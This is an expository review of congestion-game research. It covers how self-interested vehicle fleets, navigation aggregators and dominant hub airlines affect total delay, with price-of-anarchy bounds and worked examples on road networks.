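In the example, a direct road takes 18.3 when it is empty, and a small network of connected roads offers quicker routes. With only human drivers, everyone takes one of the quicker routes, which takes about 13.9 with the example's road parameters. If nobody else moved, an automated vehicle that switched to the direct road would save at least 18.8 on the quicker routes, counting its own time and the delay it causes others. Since that is more than 18.3, it takes the direct road. But human drivers then change routes to use the space it leaves,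 and the actual saving is only 18.27, which is less than the direct road takes.

With those parameters, total delay rises until about 5 per cent of vehicles are automated, but by less than 0.1 per cent. Beyond that share, the automated vehicles also begin to use other routes. Like the fleet in Cominetti and colleagues' example, they take everyone else's routes as given when they choose their own.

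Yi and Wei also prove that total delay cannot rise if no route carries more human drivers than it did before the automated vehicles arrived. In that case, the automated vehicles have replaced human drivers without pushing any of them onto worse routes. This always holds on a chain of parallel roads, where everyone passes through the same junctions in the same order and chooses only among the roads between one junction and the next.

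### How large a fleet would bring about the optimum

On parallel roads, a self-interested fleet generally must control all the traffic to reach the optimum. A smaller fleet may be enough on a city network, where its trips can differ from those of individual users. Battifarano and Qian calculated the smallest fleet that would reach the optimum in Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 roads and 528 origin-destination pairs, and in the core of Pittsburgh, with 5,449 roads and 4,881 pairs.

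Their method starts from the traffic on each road at the system optimum and looks for a division of it between a fleet and individual users that neither would want to change. Fixing the total traffic makes the problem much easier because it determines each road's travel time and how fast that time rises with traffic. Individual users may take only the quickest routes, and the fleet may take only the routes with the lowest marginal cost to itself. A solver looks for the division that meets these conditions with the fewest fleet vehicles.

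| | Sioux Falls | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fleet that brings about the system optimum | 33% of traffic | at most 83% |
| Largest fleet that leaves the user equilibrium unchanged | 79% | at least 57% |
| Reduction in total delay from user equilibrium to system optimum | 3.8% | 1.2% |

None of these fleet sizes is exact. For Sioux Falls, the solver searched for the smallest fleet for 24 hours without ruling out one about a quarter smaller than the reported 33 per cent. It searched for the largest harmless fleet for two hours, and the true figure could be higher than 79 per cent. The full Pittsburgh problem was too big to solve, so Battifarano and Qian used a simplified version that gives only a bound. They also chose how closely the solution must match the optimal traffic pattern, setting this tolerance so that a related calculation would agree with earlier published results.

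In Sioux Falls, a fleet with a third of the traffic could remove all the avoidable delay, while one with more than three quarters could remove none of it. The outcome depends on which trips the fleet serves. In both calculations the solver can assign any trips to the fleet, but a real company would have to take the customers it could get. In the solutions that reach the optimum, half of the fleet's vehicles serve just 10 per cent of origin-destination pairs in Sioux Falls and 20 per cent in Pittsburgh. Adding vehicles to such a fleet can even raise total delay above the minimum.

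The fleet size needed for the optimum also depends on the amount of traffic. When Battifarano and Qian varied total demand in Sioux Falls, the required fleet was small on nearly empty roads, grew as traffic increased, and shrank again at high demand.

Fleet members would gain at these optima. In a solution for Sioux Falls with a slightly larger fleet, carrying 37 per cent of traffic, members' total delay is 4.3 per cent lower than it would be for the same trips at the user equilibrium. In Pittsburgh it is 1.2 per cent lower. No one would have to pay the fleet to behave this way. A fleet that minimised everyone's total delay could reach the optimum with only 14 per cent of the traffic in Sioux Falls, but its own members would then travel for 3.4 per cent longer than at the user equilibrium.

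To judge whether fleets of this size are realistic, Battifarano and Qian cite an estimate that ride-hailing vehicles account for at most 14 per cent of the distance driven in the largest US urban areas. They also combine surveys from 2015 to 2021 to estimate that roughly 55 per cent of American drivers use a Google-owned navigation app. That would be enough for Sioux Falls if those drivers made the right trips and the app minimised its users' total travel time instead of each driver's own.

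The calculations cover a single fleet and constant traffic flow, with no rush hour that builds up and clears. Battifarano and Qian expect that several competing fleets would need a larger combined share to reach the optimum, but they did not test this.

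## Whether dominant airlines hold back at congested airports

An airline with a hub at a busy airport is in a similar position to a fleet on a crowded road. Each flight it adds at a peak hour delays its own other flights as well as everyone else's. At most US airports in the period that economists have studied, little besides the delay to its own flights discouraged an airline from adding one. As Ater (2010) notes in *Internalization of Congestion at U.S. Hub Airports*, aircraft took off and landed in the order they joined the queue, and landing charges depended on an aircraft's weight, not the time of day. Since 1988, large US airlines have had to report the timing of individual flights to the government, so there are decades of records of how they behave.

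### The predicted effect of dominance

Like a fleet on a road, an airline with a share s of the flights in a busy period should take into account a fraction s of the delay one more flight causes. *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (Brueckner 2002) derives this result for airlines that take each other's schedules as given. If two airports have the same runways and demand, the one with the more dominant airline should therefore have shorter delays.

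Researchers usually measure dominance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the airlines' shares. It is 1 for a single airline, 0.25 for four equal ones, and 0.52 when one airline has 70 per cent of the flights and three others have 10 per cent each. The index suits this test because it equals the average fraction of the delay that airlines should take into account. A flight picked at random has a probability s of belonging to an airline with share s, and that airline counts a fraction s of the delay.

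Brueckner compared the 25 busiest US airports and found fewer delays at the more concentrated ones. The comparison used annual figures, and with only 25 airports it is hard to separate the effect of dominance from other ways hubs differ.

### Bunching flights for connections

Some of the airports most dominated by one airline, including Atlanta and Detroit, have had among the worst delays. *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (Mayer and Sinai, 2003) explains this by the value of connections. If a hub airline already flies to 50 cities, adding one more creates 100 new connecting routes, 50 in each direction. Passengers dislike long waits between flights, so the airline lands many aircraft close together and sends them out again soon after, which creates queues. An airline could take into account every minute of delay to its own flights and still decide that the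 connections are worth more, so a test of whether dominant airlines hold back has to separate the effect of dominance from the effect of being a hub.

Mayer and Sinai used records of 66.4 million flights from 1988 to 2000, covering more than 250 airports, and ran their main regressions on the Friday flights. They defined delay as the time from scheduled departure to actual arrival, minus the shortest such time on the same route in the same month. Delays averaged about 30 minutes.

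Flights out of the largest hubs took 7.2 minutes longer than flights out of non-hub airports, and flights into those hubs took 4.5 minutes longer. Dominance had the predicted effect, but it was smaller than the hub effect. When Mayer and Sinai compared different airports, those with an index 0.2 higher had 1.3 to 1.4 minutes less delay. When they compared each airport with itself over time, a rise of 0.2 went with only 0.3 to 0.6 minutes less delay. The second method removes lasting differences between airports, such as runway capacity, but it also discards much of the variation in dominance.

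Most of the extra delay at hubs fell on the hub airline. At the largest hubs, its departures took 5.6 minutes longer than other airlines' departures from the same airport, and its arrivals took 2.8 minutes longer. The other airlines had no connections to arrange there and spread their flights fairly evenly over the day.

Federal caps on hourly flights also affected the estimates. The four airports with caps all had low concentration, so the caps reduced delay where theory predicts the most delay. Moving from a concentration index of 0.4 to a single airline reduced delay by 1.1 to 1.6 minutes with these airports in the data, and by 1.9 to 2.3 minutes without them. Regulators later removed the cap at LaGuardia in New York, where the index was 0.22. Airlines immediately added flights, and the airport soon had about a quarter of all US delays longer than 15 minutes.

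### Late by the clock or late by the timetable

Rupp (2007), in *Do Carriers Internalize Congestion Costs?*, found that whether dominant airlines appear to hold back can depend on how delay is defined. In July 2003, the 8 a.m. flights from Boston to LaGuardia averaged within a minute of their scheduled 74 minutes, but the fastest flight that month took 40. The 8 a.m. flights were therefore close to schedule but took about 34 minutes longer than an uncongested trip.

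Airlines know when queues will form and add the expected wait to their timetables, a practice called padding. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Flight Delayed Again*, Sinai objects to official punctuality figures because a padded flight can arrive on time and still take half an hour longer.

Rupp drew a random sample of about 505,000 US flights from 1995 to 2004. In the basic regressions, delay beyond the fastest time was shorter at concentrated airports, as Mayer and Sinai had found, but delay beyond the timetable was longer. When Rupp added weather, aircraft size, how full the flights were, time of day and several other factors, concentration no longer had any clear relation to delay beyond the fastest time. Delay beyond the timetable was still longer at concentrated airports.

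Rupp concluded that dominant airlines do not internalise congestion. The timetable results are weak evidence for this because they reflect both how many flights an airline schedules in a busy hour and how much time it allows for each. A dominant airline that allowed less time than its rivals would look worse even if it caused no extra congestion. The lack of a relation between the index and delays beyond the fastest time is a more serious problem for the theory, though this result did not hold in every version of the analysis. In an appendix on the 31 busiest airports, Rupp accounted for how close each airport was to its hourly capacity, but not for other lasting differences between airports. In that version, these delays were more than a minute shorter at each end of the flight when the index was 0.22 higher.

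The fastest time is an imperfect benchmark too, since it may come from a day with a strong tailwind or from a faster aircraft. About 16 of the 30 minutes in Mayer and Sinai's average arose in the air, and they attributed much of that to wind and weather. Daniel and Harback (2005), in *Do Airlines that Dominate Traffic at Hub Airports Experience Less Delay?*, counted only the delay from queues that form when traffic temporarily exceeds an airport's capacity. When they used this measure to repeat Brueckner's and Mayer and Sinai's tests at 27 large US airports, the evidence for internalisation disappeared.

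Some of the cost of congestion comes from longer scheduled stops, which don't count as delay. At the largest hubs, the hub airline typically scheduled 56 minutes on the ground between an aircraft's flights, compared with 45 minutes for other airlines. The extra time kept a late arrival from delaying the next departure, but it left expensive aircraft idle.

### When rivals would take the space

Daniel (1995) makes the main argument against internalisation in *Congestion Pricing and Capacity of Large Hub Airports*. He modelled the queues at Minneapolis-St Paul minute by minute and tested several assumptions about how the dominant airline, Northwest, behaved. Northwest's flights were too tightly bunched for an airline that took into account the delays its flights caused one another. A model in which airlines scheduled every flight without regard to the delay it caused fitted better. Daniel's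 explanation was that if Northwest gave up flights at the peak, smaller airlines would add their own and the queue would be as long as before.

Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?*, showed that one simple model can produce both sides' results. Suppose a flight in a busy period earns 100 before delay costs, and each flight in that period adds 1 to every flight's delay cost. With F flights, each earns 100 − F. Passengers pay the same overall price in money and time in every case, so the airlines' combined profit also measures welfare.

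| Who schedules flights | Large airline's flights | Other flights | Total flights | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One airline | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Two equal airlines that take each other's flights as given | 33 | 33 | 67 | 2,222 |
| A large airline that anticipates one rival's response | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1,875 |
| A large airline that anticipates many small rivals' responses | Any number up to 100 | The rest | 100 | 0 |

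When the large airline has a single rival that responds, the rival adds half a flight for each flight the large airline cuts. When it faces many small airlines, they keep adding flights until another flight would earn nothing, so the total always reaches 100. If the large airline cuts ten flights, they add ten. It therefore gains nothing by holding back, and it schedules flights as if it ignored the delay they cause to its own aircraft.

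This is the same offsetting as on roads, except that the large airline anticipates it. The offsetting is complete only if passengers regard the airlines' flights as interchangeable. If some passengers prefer the large airline, its rivals replace only part of what it cuts, so it takes part of its own congestion into account. A small rival at a hub can be an airline that is large elsewhere but has only a few flights there.

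Daniel and Harback extended the test to 27 major US airports in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?* (2008). They calculated the queue for every minute of peak travel days and separately measured the delay an aircraft experiences, the delay it causes its own airline's other aircraft, and the delay it causes other airlines. An airline that takes into account the delay its aircraft cause each other should spread its flights more widely than one that does not. The tests largely rejected the hypothesis that dominant airlines take this delay into account.

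Mayer and Sinai dispute the assumption in Daniel's 1995 model that small airlines want to fly at the same peak times as the hub airline. If the peaks exist because of the hub airline's connections, its rivals have little reason to move into them. At hubs, the timing of other airlines' flights was almost uncorrelated with the timing of the hub airline's (−0.05). Tests based on bunching also depend on the value the model uses for a connection. If that value is too low, an airline that takes all of its own delay into account will appear to ignore that delay.

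A hub airline might also want its rivals to suffer delay. *Congesting the commons* makes this argument using the example of Newark, where Continental scheduled 79 per cent of the flights in question. Delay there falls mostly on Continental, but it may also keep other airlines away. An airline with this motive would schedule more flights than its own delay costs justify, and it would be hard to distinguish in a test from an airline that ignored those costs.

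### Inside the rush

Ater looked only at a hub's busiest periods, because an airline has little reason to hold back when the runway is free. Hub airlines schedule their arrivals and departures in bursts called banks. In October 2000, at 16 US hubs, hub airlines operated about 90 per cent of the flights in banks but less than half of those outside them.

Banks were longer and less dense when the hub airline had more of the flights. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration lengthened a departing bank by 5.6 minutes and an arriving one by 7.7 minutes. Longer banks had shorter queues, which saved each flight about 0.4 minutes before take-off and 0.75 minutes before landing. Ater measured these delays against an unobstructed taxi time and the fastest flight time, so schedule padding could not affect them.

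Connecting passengers complicate the comparison, because a hub airline with many of them may have both a larger share and a stronger reason to keep its banks short. To get round this, Ater predicted concentration from each airport's gate leases, which usually last for years. But these leases differ mainly between airports, so the results for bank length could still reflect other lasting differences among the 16 hubs. Ater also took the number of flights in each bank as fixed, so the results don't rule out an airline spacing its flights well but scheduling too many.

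Arriving banks lasted over three minutes longer than departing ones. Ater sees this as further evidence, since waiting in the air costs more than waiting on the ground. Mayer and Sinai offer another reason for bunching departures: if many flights leave at about the same time, the airline can send off whichever aircraft arrive first.

### Evidence from Europe and since 2020

European data are harder to interpret because many busy airports allocate slots, which are permissions to land or take off at a given time. There were 215 slot-coordinated airports worldwide in summer 2025, according to Adler, Andreana and De Jong (2026). Silva, Verhoef and van den Berg (2012), in *Airlines' Strategic Interactions and Airport Pricing in a Dynamic Bottleneck Model*, note that models of airlines competing through queues do not directly apply where a regulator controls flight times in this way. An airline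 must also typically use a slot at least 80 per cent of the time to keep it, so if it cut flights to relieve congestion, it could lose the slots to a rival.

A dominant airline has little competitive pressure to be punctual, but its late flights disrupt more of its own operations. Calzada and Fageda (2023) studied daily flights at six Spanish airports in 2017 and 2018. They found that when airlines with hub networks had a large presence at the destination, they had fewer delays than other airlines. This is consistent with internalisation, but the airlines may also have handled their existing flights better, which would reduce delay without any restraint in scheduling.

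Recent delays also have a large cause unrelated to airline shares. IATA's *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026) puts the cost of delays from the US air traffic system at $10.9 billion between 2015 and 2025, mostly because of limited capacity and staff shortages. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports a similar cost of €16.1 billion in Europe, with more than 70 per cent due to shortages of control capacity and staff. Both figures come from IATA, the airlines' trade association, which has an interest in blaming air traffic control. Still, any new comparison of airports would have to separate out these delays first.

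The dispute remains open. Ater's results make it hard to believe that dominant airlines ignore their own congestion altogether, but the savings are under a minute per flight, and the larger effects found by comparing airports depend heavily on the method used. Economists also disagree about how much the answer matters for landing fees. According to Rupp, Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston found that adjusting fees for internalisation would improve welfare only minimally compared with ignoring it. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, warn that charging airlines for delay they already take into account would be a costly mistake.

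### From runways to software

Airlines decide how many flights to offer and when, whereas a navigation service mostly routes trips that people have already chosen to make. Ater's results are the closest parallel because they concern how an airline spreads a given number of flights over the available minutes.

Other drivers are likely to fill the road space a fleet frees up more quickly than rival airlines fill gaps in a hub airline's schedule. A rival airline needs an aircraft, a crew, a gate and a new timetable, whereas a driver only has to see that a road has cleared. Evidence that a hub airline spaces out its flights therefore does not show that a fleet would reduce total delay by spreading out its cars.

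Airlines also have a different objective from a fleet that minimises travel time. Rupp cites an estimate that a minute of flight delay costs about $99 in 2000 dollars, of which $55 is passengers' time. An airline bears the cost of passengers' time only if delays make people pay less or fly with someone else, whereas such a fleet counts its clients' time directly. A robotaxi company could still have reasons to bunch its cars, such as meeting each train at a station, so high delay there would not prove that it ignored the delay its cars cause each other.

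A regulator studying software aggregators would face the same choice of benchmark. If a navigation app's predicted arrival times already include the traffic it causes, its users will arrive on time even when the roads are congested. Travel times on clear roads would be a better comparison. An aggregator's share can also vary by time of day, not just by road. At Washington Dulles, the concentration index was 0.38 for the airport as a whole but nearly 0.8 during the hub airline's banks of flights.

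## How the number and size of competing aggregators change the result

When a city has several navigation services or robotaxi companies, each ignores the delay it causes its rivals' vehicles, just as a single fleet ignores the delay it causes individual users. How much this adds to total delay depends on the number of aggregators and on whether they serve the same trips.

### Equal aggregators on Pigou's roads

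Suppose K aggregators each control 1/K of the traffic on Pigou's two roads, and there are no individual users. The wide road always takes time 1, and the narrow road takes time x when it carries x units of traffic.

1. If each aggregator sends y units down the narrow road, that road takes Ky. An aggregator's own marginal cost is Ky + y there and 1 on the wide road.
2. The two are equal when y = 1/(K + 1), so the narrow road carries K/(K + 1) in total.
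3. Total delay is K²/(K + 1)² on the narrow road plus 1/(K + 1) on the wide one, which comes to (K² + K + 1)/(K + 1)².

| Aggregators (K) | Traffic on the narrow road | Total delay | Price of anarchy | Price of anarchy if the narrow road takes x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 1.037 | 1.061 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.813 | 1.083 | 1.156 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 1.223 | 1.586 |
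| Individual users | 1 | 1 | 1.333 | 2.150 |

Two aggregators leave a ninth of the avoidable delay in place, three leave a quarter, and ten leave about two thirds. K equal aggregators do as well as one fleet that carries 2/(K + 1) of the traffic while individual users make up the rest, so ten match a single fleet with 18 per cent of the traffic. The last column uses a steeper delay function, closer to the ones planners use for real roads. With this function, delay is more than twice the optimum when there are only individual users, but about 6 per cent above it with two aggregators.

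### Why the loss grows with the number of equal aggregators

Cominetti and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds on any network where equal aggregators all send traffic between the same two points. The proof uses a potential function, a single quantity that the aggregators minimise between them although none of them is trying to:

P(x) = Σ_a x_a c_a(x_a) + (K − 1) Σ_a ∫₀^{x_a} c_a(t) dt

The first sum is total delay. The second is what individual users together minimise when each takes the quickest route. Sending a little more traffic down road a raises P at a rate of K c_a(x_a) + x_a c_a'(x_a). Dividing by K gives c_a(x_a) + (x_a/K) c_a'(x_a), which is the own marginal cost of an aggregator with 1/K of the road's traffic. So no aggregator can gain by rerouting when the traffic pattern minimises P.

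With one aggregator, the second sum disappears, leaving only total delay. Each additional aggregator gives the second sum more weight, so at the new minimum the second sum is the same or lower and total delay is the same or higher. A pattern that lowered both would already have been better with fewer aggregators. As K grows without limit, the pattern approaches the user equilibrium, so equal aggregators never cause more total delay than individual users would. The result extends to many origins and destinations if, for each pair, all the aggregators have the same amount of traffic, as two robotaxi companies with identical customer bases would.

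For affine delay functions, Cominetti and colleagues also find the exact worst case for K equal aggregators with one origin and destination, 4K²/((K + 1)(3K − 1)). It occurs on Pigou's roads when the narrow road takes Kx/(K + 1) instead of x. Even when all the traffic is on that road, each aggregator's own marginal cost there is 1, so none has a reason to use the wide road.

### Unequal sizes

The potential function still gives the total traffic on each road when aggregators differ in size, provided every aggregator uses every road that any of them uses. On Pigou's roads, an aggregator with 60 per cent of the traffic and one with 40 per cent each send a third of a unit down the narrow road. Total delay is 0.778, the same as with two equal aggregators.

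The aggregators' relative size affects the result only when the smaller one has less than a third of the traffic. The smaller aggregator then sends all its traffic down the narrow road, as individual users would. If the split is 80 to 20, the narrow road carries 0.6 of the traffic and total delay is 0.76. On this network, a lopsided pair of aggregators causes less total delay than a balanced pair.

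### Two companies with different customers

Potential functions of this kind do not cover aggregators that serve different trips, and such aggregators can do worse than individual users. In an example from Cominetti and colleagues, this happens with two companies that route 2 and 3 units of traffic. Each company has its own road, and they share a third. When a road carries x units, the delay is x on the smaller company's road and the shared road, and 2x on the larger company's road. Individual users would reach the optimum, a total delay of 10, with 2 units on the smaller company's road, 2 on the shared road and 1 on the larger company's road.

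That pattern does not last once each company minimises its own total. The smaller company has all its traffic on its own road, where its own marginal cost is 2 + 2 = 4. Its own marginal cost is only 2 on the shared road, where it has no vehicles, so it starts moving traffic there. The larger company's own marginal cost is 4 on both of its roads, so it has no reason to move traffic until the smaller company's traffic arrives.

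Let p be the smaller company's traffic on the shared road and q the larger one's. At equilibrium, each company has the same own marginal cost on both of its roads:

- Smaller company: 2(2 − p) = (p + q) + p
- Larger company: 4(3 − q) = (p + q) + q

The solution is p = 12/23, or about 0.52, and q = 44/23, or about 1.91. The larger company has withdrawn only 0.09 units in response to the 0.52 that the smaller one brought in. The three roads now carry 34/23, 56/23 and 25/23 units, and total delay is 5,542/529, or about 10.48.

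At this equilibrium, one more unit on the shared road adds 4.87 to total delay, compared with 2.96 on the smaller company's own road and 4.35 on the larger company's. The smaller company ignores 1.91 of the delay it adds on the shared road, and the larger ignores 0.52. Because the shared road has a slope of 1, each amount equals the other company's traffic on it. The smaller company's total delay falls from 4 to 3.46, while the larger company's rises from 6 to 7.02.

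Cominetti and colleagues mention a more elaborate example, also with delays proportional to traffic, in which the price of anarchy is at least 1.17. Harks (2010), in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow*, proves that with such delays the price of anarchy never exceeds about 1.46 for any number of aggregators.

### Limits on the loss with affine delays

Adding a constant to the delay on each road makes worse outcomes possible. Cominetti and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most (3K + 1)/(2K + 2) for K aggregators of any size on any network with affine delays. The table compares this bound with the results for equal aggregators.

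| Aggregators (K) | Pigou's roads, equal aggregators | Worst case for equal aggregators, one origin and destination | Upper limit for any aggregators on any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.037 | 1.067 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 1.083 | 1.125 | 1.250 |
| 10 | 1.223 | 1.254 | 1.409 |
| No limit on K | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.500 |

The proof that the loss never exceeds 3/2 resembles the proof of the 4/3 bound for individual users. Let x be the traffic at equilibrium and y the traffic at the optimum, and let x_a^k and y_a^k be aggregator k's traffic on road a in each case.

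1. At equilibrium, no aggregator gains by moving a small part of its traffic towards its routes in the optimal pattern. So the sum of (c_a(x_a) + x_a^k c_a'(x_a))(y_a^k − x_a^k) over all roads and aggregators is at least zero.
2. Rearranging gives C(x) ≤ Σ_a [y_a c_a(x_a) + c_a'(x_a) Σ_k x_a^k (y_a^k − x_a^k)].
3. On a road with slope q, the term in square brackets exceeds the optimal delay y_a c_a(y_a) by q times y_a(x_a − y_a) + Σ_k x_a^k (y_a^k − x_a^k). The sum over k is at most y_a²/4, so the excess is at most q(x_a y_a − 3y_a²/4). That is never more than q x_a²/3, which is at most a third of the road's equilibrium delay.
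4. Hence C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/3, and so C(x) ≤ (3/2) C(y).

For individual users, the sum over k is missing, which lowers the limit to 4/3. The sum is largest when the optimum reserves a road for one aggregator but outsiders make up two thirds of the road's traffic at equilibrium. The aggregator should send more vehicles there, but it holds back because they would delay the vehicles it already has on the road, and the outsiders stay.

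Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, turned this type of argument into a general method. For a given class of delay functions, one looks for numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that the bracketed term in step 2 is at most λ y_a c_a(y_a) + μ x_a c_a(x_a) on every possible road. Summing over the roads gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ). In the proof above, λ is 1 and μ is 1/3. The method is "local" because it uses only small steps towards the optimum, whereas ordinary smoothness is based on each player switching fully to its optimal routes. Raimondo (2020) treated both as special cases of a single approach.

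Roughgarden and Schoppmann prove that the best limit obtained this way is exact for every class of delay functions that meets some mild technical conditions. The limit also covers correlated equilibria, in which players act on recommendations from a common random source and none gains by departing from its own recommendation. Aggregators that respond to related traffic signals could behave like this, and the worst-case limit would still hold.

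### Concentration and the loss

For aggregators that share one origin and destination, Cominetti and colleagues give another limit for affine delays, (4 − H)/(3 − H), where H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the aggregators' traffic shares. Economists use this index to measure dominance among airlines. The limit is 4/3 when all the aggregators are tiny, 1.4 for two equal ones, and 3/2 for a monopoly.

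A monopoly reaches the optimum, so the formula is too high by half when the market is most concentrated. The error enters at step 3 of the proof, which sets each aggregator's equilibrium traffic on the road to half its optimal traffic there, because that amount makes the sum over k largest. Nothing in this step requires these amounts to add up to the actual traffic on the road, as they would have to under a monopoly, where all the traffic belongs to one aggregator. Cominetti and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit is loose near monopoly, and that the true worst case for one origin and destination is strictly below 3/2.

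The formula shows that the upper limit on the price of anarchy falls when companies' shares become more similar, though it has been described as showing that the price of anarchy itself falls. On Pigou's roads, total delay is 0.75 with a monopoly, 0.76 with an 80 to 20 split, and 0.778 with equal shares, so the loss rises as shares become more similar. A regulator could not use the formula to predict that a more concentrated market will have more delay.

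### Steeper delays and unbounded losses

The limits rise quickly when delay grows faster than linearly with traffic. Cominetti and colleagues' method gives 2.56 for quadratic delay functions and 7.83 for cubic ones, but no finite limit for the degree-four functions that planners use. Harks lowered the first two figures and found finite limits for higher degrees by letting λ vary instead of fixing it at 1. Later work showed that these limits are exact, according to *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* (Bhaskar and Lolakapuri, 2018).

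| Highest power in the delay function | Worst case, individual users | Simple example with a large player | Worst case, large players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.343 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.981 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.287 | 11.09 |

The third column comes from the network where one fleet and a group of individual users compete for a shared road. That result does not require individual users. In the affine case, the price of anarchy still exceeds 4/3 when Cominetti and colleagues replace them with 94 or more identical aggregators. The examples in that column predate the exact results, and the true worst case is far higher. By degree ten, Harks's limit is 4,734.

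If the delay functions can have any convex shape, even two aggregators can lose an unlimited amount. Harks shows this with a shared road that has no delay until it carries M units, and each unit beyond M adds 1 to everyone's delay. One aggregator has M units on this road. The other has one unit, which can use the shared road or a route that always takes 1.

The second aggregator sends half a unit down each of its two routes. Its marginal cost on the shared road is 1/2 for the delay plus 1/2 for slowing its own vehicles, which equals the marginal cost of 1 on its other route. If M is 100, the shared road carries 100.5 units with a delay of 1/2 each, and total delay is 50.75. Total delay would have been 1 if the second aggregator had stayed off the shared road. The ratio of the two totals grows without bound as M increases.

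If the second group's members chose for themselves, they would all take the shared road, and total delay would be even worse, at 101. The extreme loss comes from a road that causes no delay up to its capacity and then slows a very large number of vehicles at once. Real bottlenecks behave somewhat like this, although delay at a junction starts to build up before it is full.

On parallel roads between two points, such a loss cannot happen with only a few aggregators. Harks proves that the price of anarchy there is at most the number of aggregators, for any convex delay functions. Whatever the others do, an aggregator can send its traffic down roads where their traffic is below the optimal level, without exceeding that level on any of them. Its total delay would then be at most the optimal total delay for everyone. Its delay in equilibrium is no greater than under this alternative, so m aggregators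 together have at most m times the optimal total.

Another way to measure the loss is by how much more traffic a central planner could route with the same total delay. With individual users, total delay is never higher than it would be if the planner routed twice the traffic. Cominetti and colleagues showed that no fixed multiple works for all delay functions when the players are large, which disproved researchers' earlier belief that twice the traffic was enough. For affine delays, an equilibrium among any number of aggregators has no more total delay than the best possible routing of 4/3 times their traffic.

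### Worst cases and ordinary networks

These limits apply to the worst possible network and assignment of trips to aggregators. Cominetti and colleagues say they built their bad examples carefully, and they expect that delays on real roads would typically be lower with route guidance than without it. They offer no measurements to support this expectation.

Simulations of cities suggest that the usual loss is far smaller than the worst-case limits. Battifarano and Qian's results for Sioux Falls and Pittsburgh correspond to prices of anarchy of about 1.04 and 1.01, compared with a worst case of 2.15 for individual users with degree-four delays. Neither figure covers competing fleets, which could do better or worse than individual users on the same streets. The limit of 11.09 rules out a general guarantee that competition among robotaxi companies will be harmless, but it is not a forecast for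 a city with several of them.

### When there is more than one equilibrium

Orda and colleagues gave an early example of several equilibria on one network, and Bhaskar and colleagues constructed another in 2009 using very steep delay functions. Where several equilibria exist, the traffic and the delay functions alone do not determine which one will occur.

Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, finds exactly how steep the functions must be. When traffic on a road rises by 1 per cent, the slope of its delay function may rise by at most 2 + 4/(K − 1) per cent. If this holds at every level of traffic, and one more unit of traffic always costs society more on a busier road, K aggregators have a single equilibrium on any network. If a class of functions fails either condition, some network with delays from that class has several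 equilibria. (The class must allow rescaling a function and adding a constant to it.)

For a delay that grows as x^d, the slope rises by about d − 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in x. Polynomials of up to degree three therefore guarantee a single equilibrium with any number of aggregators, and those of up to degree five do so with three. The degree-four functions that planners use guarantee one with up to five aggregators but not with six. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri list simpler settings that have only one equilibrium without such a condition, including identical aggregators and networks that are close to parallel roads.

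Even a single equilibrium is a useful prediction only if the aggregators reach it. Harks studies aggregators that keep shifting traffic towards the routes with the lowest current marginal costs, with a small penalty for concentrating it. The same limit on steepness determines whether this process is sure to settle down. With three aggregators and degree-six delays, a small disturbance can grow on some networks. On parallel roads, however, an equilibrium in which every aggregator uses every road is stable against small disturbances even if the delays are steeper than the limit.

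Calculating an equilibrium in advance can also be hard. Fast methods exist for affine delays and for identical aggregators, and Bhaskar and Lolakapuri add methods for parallel roads that are fast when there are few aggregators or few roads. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) extends an approach that divides the traffic into large packets, finds an equilibrium for those, and then repeats with smaller ones. On general networks, Bhaskar and Lolakapuri prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium keeps every aggregator's total delay below a given level, so no known method is fast in all cases. A regulator who wanted to check this for a whole city might have to simulate particular patterns of demand instead.

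## What happens when aggregators merge or split

When companies of equal size serve the same trips, total delay falls as the number of companies falls. Two companies that merge stop ignoring the delay they cause each other, but the merged company also responds differently to everyone else's traffic. On some networks, this increases delay, even for the merged company's own customers.

### What the price of collusion compares

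Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010), in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, study the price of collusion, a measure they credit to Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler. It applies when individual users form groups and each group acts as an aggregator, routing its members to minimise their total delay. The price of collusion is total delay at the worst equilibrium after the groups form, divided by total delay at the user equilibrium. A value above 1 means that the groups have increased total delay.

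For any network, the price of anarchy with aggregators is the price of anarchy with individual users multiplied by the price of collusion. In the earlier example, the optimal total delay was 2.90, and a fleet raised the actual delay from 3.80 to 3.89. The price of anarchy with individual users is therefore 3.80/2.90, or 1.310, and the price of collusion is 3.89/3.80, or 1.024. Their product is 1.341.

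The price of collusion compares total delay under the companies with total delay under individual drivers, whereas a merger review compares delay before and after the merger. On Pigou's roads, total delay is 1 with individual drivers, 0.813 with three equal companies, and 0.778 after two of the three merge. The price of collusion after the merger is therefore 0.778, but a competition authority would want to compare 0.778 with 0.813. A price of collusion below 1 shows only that the companies do better than uncoordinated drivers, not whether fewer companies would do better than more.

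### Where companies do no worse than individual users

Bhaskar and colleagues list three settings where earlier work showed that the price of collusion never exceeds 1: parallel roads, equal companies with the same origin and destination, and delays that are all proportional to the same power of traffic. They add series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination, which are built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. For this result, the delay on each road must be a convex function of traffic that never falls as traffic grows.

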